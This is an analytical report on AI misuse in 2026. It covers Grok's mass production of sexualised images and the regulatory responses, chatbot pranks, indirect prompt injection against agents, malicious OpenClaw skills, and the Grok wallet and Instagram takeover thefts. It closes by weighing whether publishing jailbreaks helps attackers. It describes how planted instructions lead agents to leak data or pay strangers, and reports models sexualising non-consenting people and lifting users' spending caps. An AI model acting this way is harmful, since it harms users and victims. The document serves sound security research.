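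Musk helped to popularise the joke. On 31 December he shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests soared. By Conger and colleagues' count, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine. The editing feature was also very new, so Musk's post can't account for the whole increase.

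Musk could consent to a picture of himself in a bikini, but on 5 January a woman wrote under a sexualised picture of herself that she had not given permission and wanted it deleted immediately. The prompts for the two pictures may have been almost identical, in which case a filter that checks only the text could not tell the harmless joke from the abusive request.

### How many images?

The two main estimates come from Conger and colleagues for The New York Times and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse.

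| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

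Both estimates multiply a share by a total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's figures, which work out as:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

Using the same method, the Center found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and some people's ages may also have been misjudged.

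AI models did much of the sorting for both estimates, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. The Center defined "sexualised" broadly enough to include people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't look at the original photographs, the requests or whether anyone had consented. Its 3 million images therefore include some that nobody would object to, such as a man's joke picture of himself. The journalists counted more cautiously and left out men, so 1.8 million is the safer figure for women. One person can appear in many images, so neither figure is the number of victims.

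Even a large error wouldn't change the comparison with earlier cases. MrDeepFakes took years to accumulate its 43,000 videos, and Grok posted more sexualised images than that on an average day, although the videos were more elaborate than a single edited photograph.

### What changed after X imposed limits

On 8 January X let only paying users make images through Grok's public account, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later X said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then didn't fulfil most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules didn't apply to Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January.

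Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as containing sexual images of real people that a user had explicitly requested. One of the researchers then read every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3% of those examined. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the confirmed cases.

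Comparing this 3% with the Center's 65% doesn't show how well the limits worked, because the February study counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled, while the Center counted any sexualised picture. Nobody applied the stricter definition to the January images. The reviewer rejected more than four in ten of the conversations the model had flagged, which is a reason to be careful with any estimate that relies heavily on automated sorting.

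The remaining 1,526 cases of abuse came from 839 users. Nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each. Four out of five targets appeared to be women. The researchers classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but that share is very uncertain because the model that assigned these roles was right only about half the time.

Later reports suggest the problem continued. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit fakes still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok had sexualised people even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

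### Tools that refuse and tools that comply

Hughes and colleagues distinguish harm that requires skill in adapting an AI tool from harm that a public product, such as Grok, allows "out of the box". The Swift and Grok images show how much this difference can matter. Making the Swift images took a group of people who enjoyed looking for gaps in a filter, whereas anyone with an X account could make the Grok images in a few seconds, and many people who would never visit 4chan did.

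A filter therefore mainly affects casual users. It does little to stop committed users, who can turn to an undressing site or a downloaded model. Cambridge researchers similarly found that safeguards deter petty criminals by making misuse harder. In image abuse, however, petty offenders do much of the damage, because a single picture that a bored user makes of a classmate can harm her as much as anything a "wizard" makes.

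The fall in images after 8 January supports this, although other causes may have contributed. X introduced the charge while governments were opening investigations and newspapers were covering the story, and some users may have stopped out of fear or boredom. A charge is also an odd safeguard, because it reduces the number of people who can abuse the tool but lets those who pay carry on.

Grok complied because of choices its developer had made. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. xAI had also advertised a "spicy" mode. So the Grok case doesn't fit copying, crossing over or independent arrival very well. Users certainly copied one another's requests, but Grok carried those requests out, and the platform's owner had joined in the joke.

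### What regulators have done about Grok

Several countries banned Grok in January 2026, SpaceDaily reported, and governments elsewhere opened investigations. Britain brought forward an offence of creating such images, which had not yet been in force, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January and decided three weeks later that xAI itself was outside its powers. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act, the law Ofcom enforces, covers services where users can encounter one another's content. The Act can therefore apply to an image on X but not to the same image when someone makes it alone in the separate Grok app.

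By 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had reached no findings. If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to block the site.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She doubts that Europe needs new rules, because it has not yet enforced its existing ones.

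### The European ban on undressing apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers both systems built for this purpose and general ones whose makers leave out reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). A company can therefore break the law by selling a general tool that fulfils requests for such material by default. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

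Vergnolle's objection is strongest for X, which already had duties under the older law, and weaker for undressing sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often outside Europe. They searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to sexual fakes. Of these, 46 were women, which is the basis for their finding that about one in six women members is affected. But only eight of the 50 had fake images online at the time. Many of the others appeared in old search results or on pages that put their name or portrait beside a link to an undressing app.

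The ban's wording may also leave a gap. It covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of a person in "sexually explicit activities" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). On a plain reading, a picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither, and Grok made a great many such pictures. Courts may read the words more broadly, but a developer could try to argue that its tool stays just within the law.

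NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible on the first day of the EU's ban. The tenth, which seemed to be offline, was subject to Estonian law. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading. This approach may be more promising, because a site that ignores European law still needs customers to find it.

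One day is too soon to judge the ban, but there are reasons to doubt it will work. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found that a new US law had not reduced activity on three forums, according to Fontana and colleagues' summary. The European ban at least targets the tools as well as the pictures. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. If the ban works, European visits should fall in the coming months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, unless European users hide their location.

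## Do pranks on chatbots and AI agents lead to theft and sabotage?

Unlike a fake nude, a prank on a company's chatbot usually hurts nobody, because it produces only an embarrassing piece of text. On 15 September 2022 a few Twitter users found they could take over a bot run by Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work, and followed any instructions in them. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that hundreds of people joined in once the trick went viral. The programmer Simon Willison recorded one reply in which the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. The bot soon went offline.

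In December 2023 a software engineer looking at cars on a Chevrolet dealer's website noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT, and got it to write a computer program. According to Gizmodo, his screenshots went viral and many other people tried to manipulate it too. One of them got the chatbot to agree to sell a new Tahoe, worth at least $60,000, for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer didn't honour it. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the dealer removed the chatbot, and that the magazine's attempts to get a similar bargain elsewhere failed.

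A month later, a customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

These pranks embarrassed each company and left it without its chatbot, at least for a while. They also took up some staff time. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how the head of Fullpath, which made the dealer's chatbot, got an unusual work alert on a Sunday. But nobody got a cheap car. People copied the pranks within hours, as 4chan users had done with Tay, but thieves had no reason to, because there was nothing to steal from the chatbots. This may be why Hughes and colleagues found almost no talk of attacking business chatbots on criminal forums.

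### From an embarrassing reply to a theft

The same weakness becomes serious when a model is part of an agent, because software then acts on what the model writes. Suppose Priya uses an agent that can read and send her email. She asks it for a garden centre's opening hours, and somebody has hidden an instruction for AI systems in the centre's web page.

1. The agent downloads the page and extracts the text. Words that people can't see on the screen may come out looking the same as the rest.
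2. The agent's software passes Priya's request and the page's text to the model together, so the model can mistake the planted instruction for an order.
3. The model chooses the next action. It usually ignores the planted instruction, but occasionally treats it as part of the job.
4. The software carries out that action through Priya's accounts. Her email provider sees a program that she authorised, so it has no reason to object.

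If a stranger uses the planted text to ask for a copy of Priya's latest message from the bank, the agent sends it to them. An agent that can spend money might pay the stranger, and one that can run code might delete her files. The stranger never has to contact Priya or break into her computer. She would be safer if the agent asked her before it sent anything, but she would also have to answer a lot of questions.

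Models follow planted instructions fairly rarely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models on 100 instructions that people had planted on real web pages. Each model was asked to summarise the pages, supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 attempts, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open-weight models and 0.6% for closed models. Across all the models, the rate was highest with plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. In six cases a model pointed out the instruction but still followed it.

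A low rate can still be enough for a thief:

expected thefts = visits by agents × share that obey × share with the access the thief needs

If 10,000 agents visit a page with a planted instruction, 0.6% obey it and a tenth of those can make payments, the thief gets six payments. One planted instruction found in 2026 asked for $5,000, so six payments would total $30,000. The figure could be much lower, because the researchers tested summaries, not payments, and a model may be less likely to obey an instruction to send money than a silly request. It could be higher if the agents use small models.

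### Who plants instructions on web pages?

Khodayari and colleagues also made the most detailed count of planted instructions. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used software to look for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and two reviewers then removed the many tutorials and news articles that only discussed the subject. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 instructions with two search engines that scan machines connected to the internet.

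| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Share | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Make an AI system give itself away | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a business, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

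The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions had several purposes. Marketing accounts for about a tenth of the instructions, but the share of jokes is harder to work out. The largest group includes 1,463 requests for a story about a random topic, all from two websites, and thousands of requests for random numbers. Some of the people who wrote these were probably joking, and others wanted to spoil the data of companies that copy their pages. Site operators planted 78% of the instructions on their own sites, which fits either motive.

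Very few of the instructions look like attempted theft. Of the 13 in the last group, nine asked for a system prompt and four for other secrets. Another 157, or 1% of the total, contained commands that could do damage, such as deleting a database.

Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge what each passage was for, and had people check the results. It found pranks, marketing, attempts to keep AI systems away, and helpful notes meant to improve AI summaries. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a visitor's files. Google didn't publish the share of each kind, but reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

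At that rate the category would triple in a year. But the increase started from a small number, and Google thought that most of the destructive commands came from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. Some of the growth may therefore come from more people playing pranks.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming breakdown. Of the planted instructions on pages that Unit 42 had detected through its own monitoring, about 28.6% aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI moderators. Unit 42 gives no sample size or earlier figures for comparison. It also rated each instruction by its intended effect, so a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as "critical" even if it had almost no chance of working. A security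 company is also more likely than a general archive to come across dangerous pages, which may explain why the share aimed at destroying data is so much higher than 1%.

Some of its examples were plainly criminal, though. In December 2025 Unit 42 found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammers had hidden text on the page that made 24 different attempts to get AI systems that review adverts to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real reviewing system. Other pages were designed to make agents buy things or send money. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds examples of payment fraud and attempts to steal API keys.

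All of these surveys probably make planted instructions look more playful than they are. Searching for familiar phrases would miss a careful thief, who would avoid them. A thief could also show the planted text only to AI agents, or put it in emails or social media posts, which Common Crawl mostly doesn't include.

#### Did the authors copy public techniques?

There is some sign that they do. Unit 42 found that 85.2% of the methods for overcoming a model's safeguards relied on persuasion, such as false claims of authority, and some imitated the hobbyists' DAN prompt. However, hobbyists may have written those instructions. The 24 attempts on the scam page were neatly labelled in the code, as if someone had worked through a list of known methods. That list may have come from security researchers, who publish many.

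Google's scan is evidence that thieves don't quickly copy published attacks. In 2025, researchers published ways to steal data through planted instructions, but Google found hardly anyone using them on the pages it searched. If thieves routinely adopted whatever became public, these methods should have been among the first to appear.

It is also unclear how quickly the practice as a whole is growing. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages they had found in Common Crawl. Of those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction, so many instructions last a long time. This doesn't establish whether the total went up, because the sample excluded pages that had dropped their instructions by October 2025.

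### OpenClaw and its malicious add-ons

Criminals moved much faster when enthusiasts began installing agents on their own computers. OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free AI assistant that became very popular in late January 2026. Users can extend it with add-ons, called skills, from a public library named ClawHub. A skill consists mostly of written instructions for the agent and can have broad access to the user's files and accounts.

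Secure Blink, a security company, dates the first wave of at least 14 malicious add-ons to 27–29 January. By 1 February there were more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. Koi Security then checked the whole library with the help of an OpenClaw agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons (12%) were malicious, and that 335 of those used a fake installation requirement to put Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program, on Apple computers.

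Later counts were higher but don't agree. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February the Chinese security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. PolySwarm puts the number at 824 in mid-February, when the library had grown to more than 10,700 add-ons. That would be about 8% of the library, so the number of malicious add-ons had risen while their share had fallen. The companies may have used different definitions, and some add-ons may have disappeared between counts.

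The add-ons stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers, and keys for AI services and remote computers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, an attacker needed only a single text file and an account more than a week old to publish an add-on, and could give it a name resembling a popular one and inflate its download count.

#### How ClawHub removed them

OpenClaw's creator responded within a couple of days by letting users report suspicious add-ons. ClawHub later began screening add-ons with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and with a tool called ClawScan. ClawHub removed the add-ons used in the early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

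Screening missed some malicious add-ons. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that users could still download. Two of them installed programs that steal data, and one of these, published on 17 May, used the same false requirement as the January campaign. The third evaded both screening tools. The fourth made the agent recommend banks and brokers through links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency and push up the price of a token that the add-on's operator had bought cheaply. After Unit 42 reported the add-ons, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. In June, ClawHub began working with Nvidia on screening.

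Dangerous add-ons are hard to remove automatically because screening tools flag different ones. *After the Party* (2026) compared three tools on 61,990 add-ons and found conflicting results for 23,702, or 38%. Removing every add-on that any tool flagged could delete many harmless ones, while removing only those that all three flagged would leave up some that steal. By the end of the study, people were publishing fewer new add-ons than in the spring.

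#### Copying the hobbyists or following the users?

The attackers seem to have followed the users. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious add-ons from ClawHub and found that 607 of them, or 86%, relied on the user or agent installing a fake prerequisite. Thieves have long hidden malware in the free code libraries that programmers download, and the paper concludes that most of these add-ons moved that kind of attack to a new place. The add-ons also stole the same things as the earlier malware.

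An agent is supposed to follow the add-ons its user installs, so the attacker only has to persuade the user to install one and doesn't need a jailbreak or a clever prompt. A few of the add-ons rewrote the agent's description of its identity and purpose, which is closer to what people do on jailbreak forums. *MalSkillBench* compares what the add-ons do but doesn't trace where their creators got the idea, so a creator may have borrowed it from a forum. But there are too few add-ons of this kind for borrowing to explain the wave as a whole.

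This is independent arrival, in the terms used for jailbreaks, and it took only days. The enthusiasts attracted criminals by gathering in one place with saved passwords, cryptocurrency and agents that had access to both. There were probably few criminals, since twelve accounts published most or all of the add-ons found in the first week.

### A crypto wallet and 20,000 Instagram accounts

A theft on 4 May 2026 closely resembled the Remoteli.io prank, but this time the attacker took cryptocurrency. Grok's public account on X had a cryptocurrency wallet that a separate program, Bankrbot, could operate. The attacker posted a coded message to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok translated the message in public and tagged Bankrbot, which treated the translation as a payment order. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto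 Wallet* (2026) records a transfer of 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

Grok's reply caused harm only because another program acted on it. CryptoSlate also found signs that someone had widened the wallet's permissions beforehand, which suggests the theft was planned rather than a joke that went too far. The attacker's post has since disappeared, so it is hard to compare with public prompts. The thief may have learned from years of pranks on X bots, or may just have noticed that one bot carried out instructions posted by another.

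In the largest known case, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, without planting any text. The assistant could help people who were locked out of their accounts. Attackers told it that somebody else's account was theirs and had it attach a new email address, which let them reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* linked the method to the takeover of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Meta blamed a bug and, in a notice filed with the state of Maine, put the number of accounts probably taken over at 20,225, as reported by Roth (2026) in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*.

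Much like the pranksters who targeted the car dealer's chatbot, the attackers talked Meta's assistant into something its owner would never have agreed to. The dealer could ignore the result because its chatbot had no power to sell a car, but Meta's assistant could hand over an account.

Public instructions may have added to the Instagram thefts, but they didn't start them if Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) is right that attackers had been using the method for months. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, along with a video from pro-Iran hackers, and that the attackers defaced famous accounts with pro-Iranian images the same weekend. Meta released an emergency fix that weekend, so anyone who learned the method from Telegram had little time to use it. The dates of the 20,225 takeovers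 would show how many came after the Telegram posts. The people who published the method were also hackers showing off a break-in, not hobbyists who had found a funny flaw.

Agents that handle money may be easy targets for thieves. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* described laboratory tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models got around their users' rules and lifted the caps on spending. Nobody lost money, but the result suggests that a cap offers little protection if the agent can change it. A bank or payment company that enforced the cap itself would refuse a payment above it even if a web page had fooled the agent.

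## Does publishing an exploit help attackers more than defenders?

The Instagram thefts through Meta's support assistant could support either side of the argument about publishing exploits. Publicity seems to have ended the thefts within days, after they had gone on in secret for months, but everyone who read the posts had a working method until the fix arrived.

Supporters of publication say a company can ignore a private complaint more easily than a public one. They also say users can't avoid an unsafe product if nobody tells them about it, and other developers won't know to check their own products for the same weakness. Opponents answer that a working exploit is as useful to an attacker as to an engineer, and that most attackers could never have found it themselves. All of these arguments can be true, so whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on how many people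 learn to attack and how soon defenders can stop them.

### What tips the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out which conditions favour attackers and which favour defenders. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Researchers who published similar models borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and released their copy to show that holding it back was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments often work for software flaws but may not work for AI.

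How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another, and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a technique but not to discover it. More people fall into this zone when a technique is easy to use, as with a prompt that anybody can paste into a chatbot.

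Skilled hackers mostly don't need published jailbreaks, because they can make up their own excuse when a model refuses, as Google and Talos found. Novices do need them, but Hughes and colleagues found hardly any who could turn a chatbot's help into working malware. Making a fake nude, however, takes no further skill once someone gets past an image tool's filter. Publishing a way around an image filter is therefore probably worse than publishing an equally effective jailbreak for a coding model. That may change as agents become able to carry out whole attacks alone, since a novice might then need only the jailbreak prompt.

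How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the weakness, whether publicity brings in more people to work on it, whether a fix exists, and how cheaply it can reach everyone. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some misuse of AI is similarly hard to fix. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which engineers cannot patch.

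Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they wrote before ChatGPT, mainly about new tools that people could use to harm society. A jailbreak is more like a software flaw than voice cloning is, because it is a flaw in a product, and the developer can fix it if the product is hosted.

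They also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. This advice suits jailbreak forums, where several people may race to post the first jailbreak of a new model. Each can truthfully say that staying silent would only have delayed publication by a day, but together they ensure that the jailbreak is published.

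### How often do attackers use published software flaws?

Attackers leave most published software flaws alone. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports figures from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks flaws attackers are known to have used. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was about the same.

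A published flaw is often only a description, though, and a jailbreak post contains the working exploit. A closer comparison is with flaws for which somebody has written attack code. According to a Business Wire announcement, VulnCheck found such code for 10,480 of the flaws registered in 2025. It added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones that year, of which 47.7%, or about 422, were from 2025. Even if code existed for every one of those, the share that attackers used within the year was at most:

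422 ÷ 10,480 ≈ 4%

The share must be higher for code that works, because many supposed exploits are useless. Peterson (2026) explains in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that when VulnCheck's reviewers reject one from the code-sharing site GitHub, it is usually because it contains no exploit.

These rates are rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 newly published flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited in eight months of 2026, but it warns against dividing one number by the other. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the first number even if attackers do nothing different. The lists of exploited flaws also have gaps. In November 2026 attackers started using five new flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of publication. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, found none of the program's flaws on the US government's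 list of exploited flaws, although decoy servers recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. Those attacks all came from 12 internet addresses, so a high attack count doesn't necessarily mean there are many attackers.

Estimates of how quickly attackers act differ much more:

- CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws. Attackers tried 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within a week.
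- Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, gives the figure in the title for Rapid7's data from the third quarter of 2026, which covers only 43 serious flaws.
- VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.
- Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, used 1,732 flaws from the US government's list and got a median of 242 days. For 45% of them, the gap was more than a year.

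The figures probably differ largely because they use different dates. CrowdSec records the first attacks that its network of servers detects, whereas Heaton measured the time until the government confirmed an attack, which may have begun long before it was confirmed. The shorter figures are therefore a better guide to how fast attackers can move, but they apply only to the small minority of flaws that attackers use.

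Publication also can't be the cause of every attack that follows it. Attackers used 23% of the flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026 on or before the day of publication. Some may have read the announcement and acted within hours, but others must have already known about the flaw.

Nobody keeps a comparable list for jailbreaks, so the share that criminals use is unknown. If it is close to the software figure, most jailbreak posts make no difference to crime, and nearly all the harm comes from a few that criminals quickly start using. The person posting a jailbreak usually can't tell in advance whether it will be one of those few.

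### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

An attacker who reads about a software flaw has to find a computer running the faulty program and often has to write or adapt code. Someone who reads about a jailbreak for a public chatbot can skip these steps because they already have access to the chatbot.

Flaws in AI products can also be faster to repair than flaws in other software. A software company may publish a patch promptly and then wait months or years for its customers to install it. Sultan (2026) reports a figure from the telecoms company Verizon that only 26% of detected flaws on CISA's list of those known to be used by attackers were fully fixed. A developer that hosts its own AI model, however, can change it for every user at once. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, no customer had to install anything.

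Attackers can also use a software patch to learn where the flaw was. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. They also found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell rapidly afterwards. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a hosted classifier to see what changed, so a developer can quietly fix a jailbreak without causing such a spike.

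But repairs to a model are less complete than software patches, which Shevlane and Dafoe could assume fully remove a flaw. A model's developer usually blocks a technique and some variations on it, and forum users then look for a rewording that still works. The block can also affect innocent users. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, began to flag harmless coding more often. Willison quoted an argument that the behaviour Amazon had found was defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't remove it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

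One jailbreak can also work on several companies' products. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, issued a notice about two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek and others. Publishing such a prompt exposes all of these products at once, and the prompt stays useful until the last company has fixed its own product.

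Publishing an exploit for an open-weight model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, just as publishing couldn't fix the master-key locks. It may not help attackers much either, because they can easily get versions that never refuse. Publishing mainly helps people who are still deciding whether to build a product on the model.

### A worked example

The competing effects of publishing are easier to compare in attacker-days, the number of attackers multiplied by the number of days they can use a technique. Publishing reduces harm if it lowers this total. Suppose five attackers have found a jailbreak for a hosted model, and it will keep working for 240 days if nobody publishes it. Publishing it raises the number of attackers to 200 but prompts the developer to repair the model sooner.

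| What the finder does | Attackers | Days until repair | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 5 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Publishes, with a repair in a week | 200 | 7 | 1,400 |
| Publishes, with a faster repair | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Tells only the developer | 5 | 30 | 150 |

The attacker numbers are invented, and the table assumes that every attacker does equal harm each day. On these numbers, publishing is better than silence only if the repair takes less than six days (1,200 ÷ 200). Publishing multiplies the number of attackers by 40, so it must shorten the jailbreak's life by a factor of more than 40 to reduce the total harm.

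Assuming that all attackers do equal harm probably makes publication look worse than it is, because people who can find a jailbreak themselves are likely to be more dangerous than people who copy one. Suppose each of the original five does ten times as much harm as a newcomer. Without publication, the five do as much harm in total as one newcomer would in 12,000 days. After publication, the five and 195 newcomers together do as much harm each day as one newcomer would in 245 days, so publication leads to less harm if the developer fixes the flaw within about 49 days.

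The argument that publicity forces a repair depends on the developer's response, and repair times vary widely. Meta repaired its support assistant in a weekend. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order in June, while the model was offline and the company had strong reasons to hurry. But in 2023, many of the popular prompts that Shen and colleagues tested still worked on ChatGPT months after people had posted them. If publication had brought 200 attackers without speeding up the repair, the total in the table would have been 48,000 attacker-days.

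In this example, telling only the developer is much better than publishing the exploit, even though the repair takes a month. Only the developer can repair a hosted model, so nobody else needs the working prompt. Free software is different because any competent reader might write the patch. A public post can still put pressure on the company while describing the weakness only in general terms.

If the developer ignores the report, the total returns to 1,200 attacker-days. Security researchers deal with this by telling the developer first and publishing after a set deadline, whether or not there is a fix. In the example, waiting 30 days before publishing adds only 150 attacker-days if the developer does nothing, and prevents far more if it acts.

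A deadline doesn't guarantee a repair, though. *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) tracked 1,611 software flaws that AI had found, all with a 90-day limit before publication. By 21 July 2026, only 27 had patches. Some of the deadlines may not have passed by then, but reports of flaws seem to be arriving faster than people can fix them. A similar backlog of jailbreaks could develop if AI systems start finding them in large numbers.

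### Bounties, contests and unanswered reports

Bounties pay people to report flaws privately, which won't appeal much to those who want an audience. A contest can offer them a prize and something to boast about.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* describes an early Anthropic contest in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a protected version of Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. None got answers to more than five. In a separate test, 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts worked on an unprotected Claude, compared with 4.4% on the protected one.

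The safeguard did well, but these results have limits. Participants spent an average of about 16 hours, while a well-funded criminal group could spend months. The 4.4% amounts to 440 successful prompts, and an attacker who automates prompt writing needs only one that gives a useful answer. Still, Anthropic learned about the weaknesses under controlled conditions, which it couldn't have done by waiting for people to post them on a forum.

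When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, Anthropic invited researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws and often pay for them. The company said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also said it would start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed them, and would tell the government about significant ones. Anthropic announced this before it had any results. To judge the programme, outsiders would need to know how many valid reports it received, how long the fixes took, and how many of the reported techniques appeared in public anyway.

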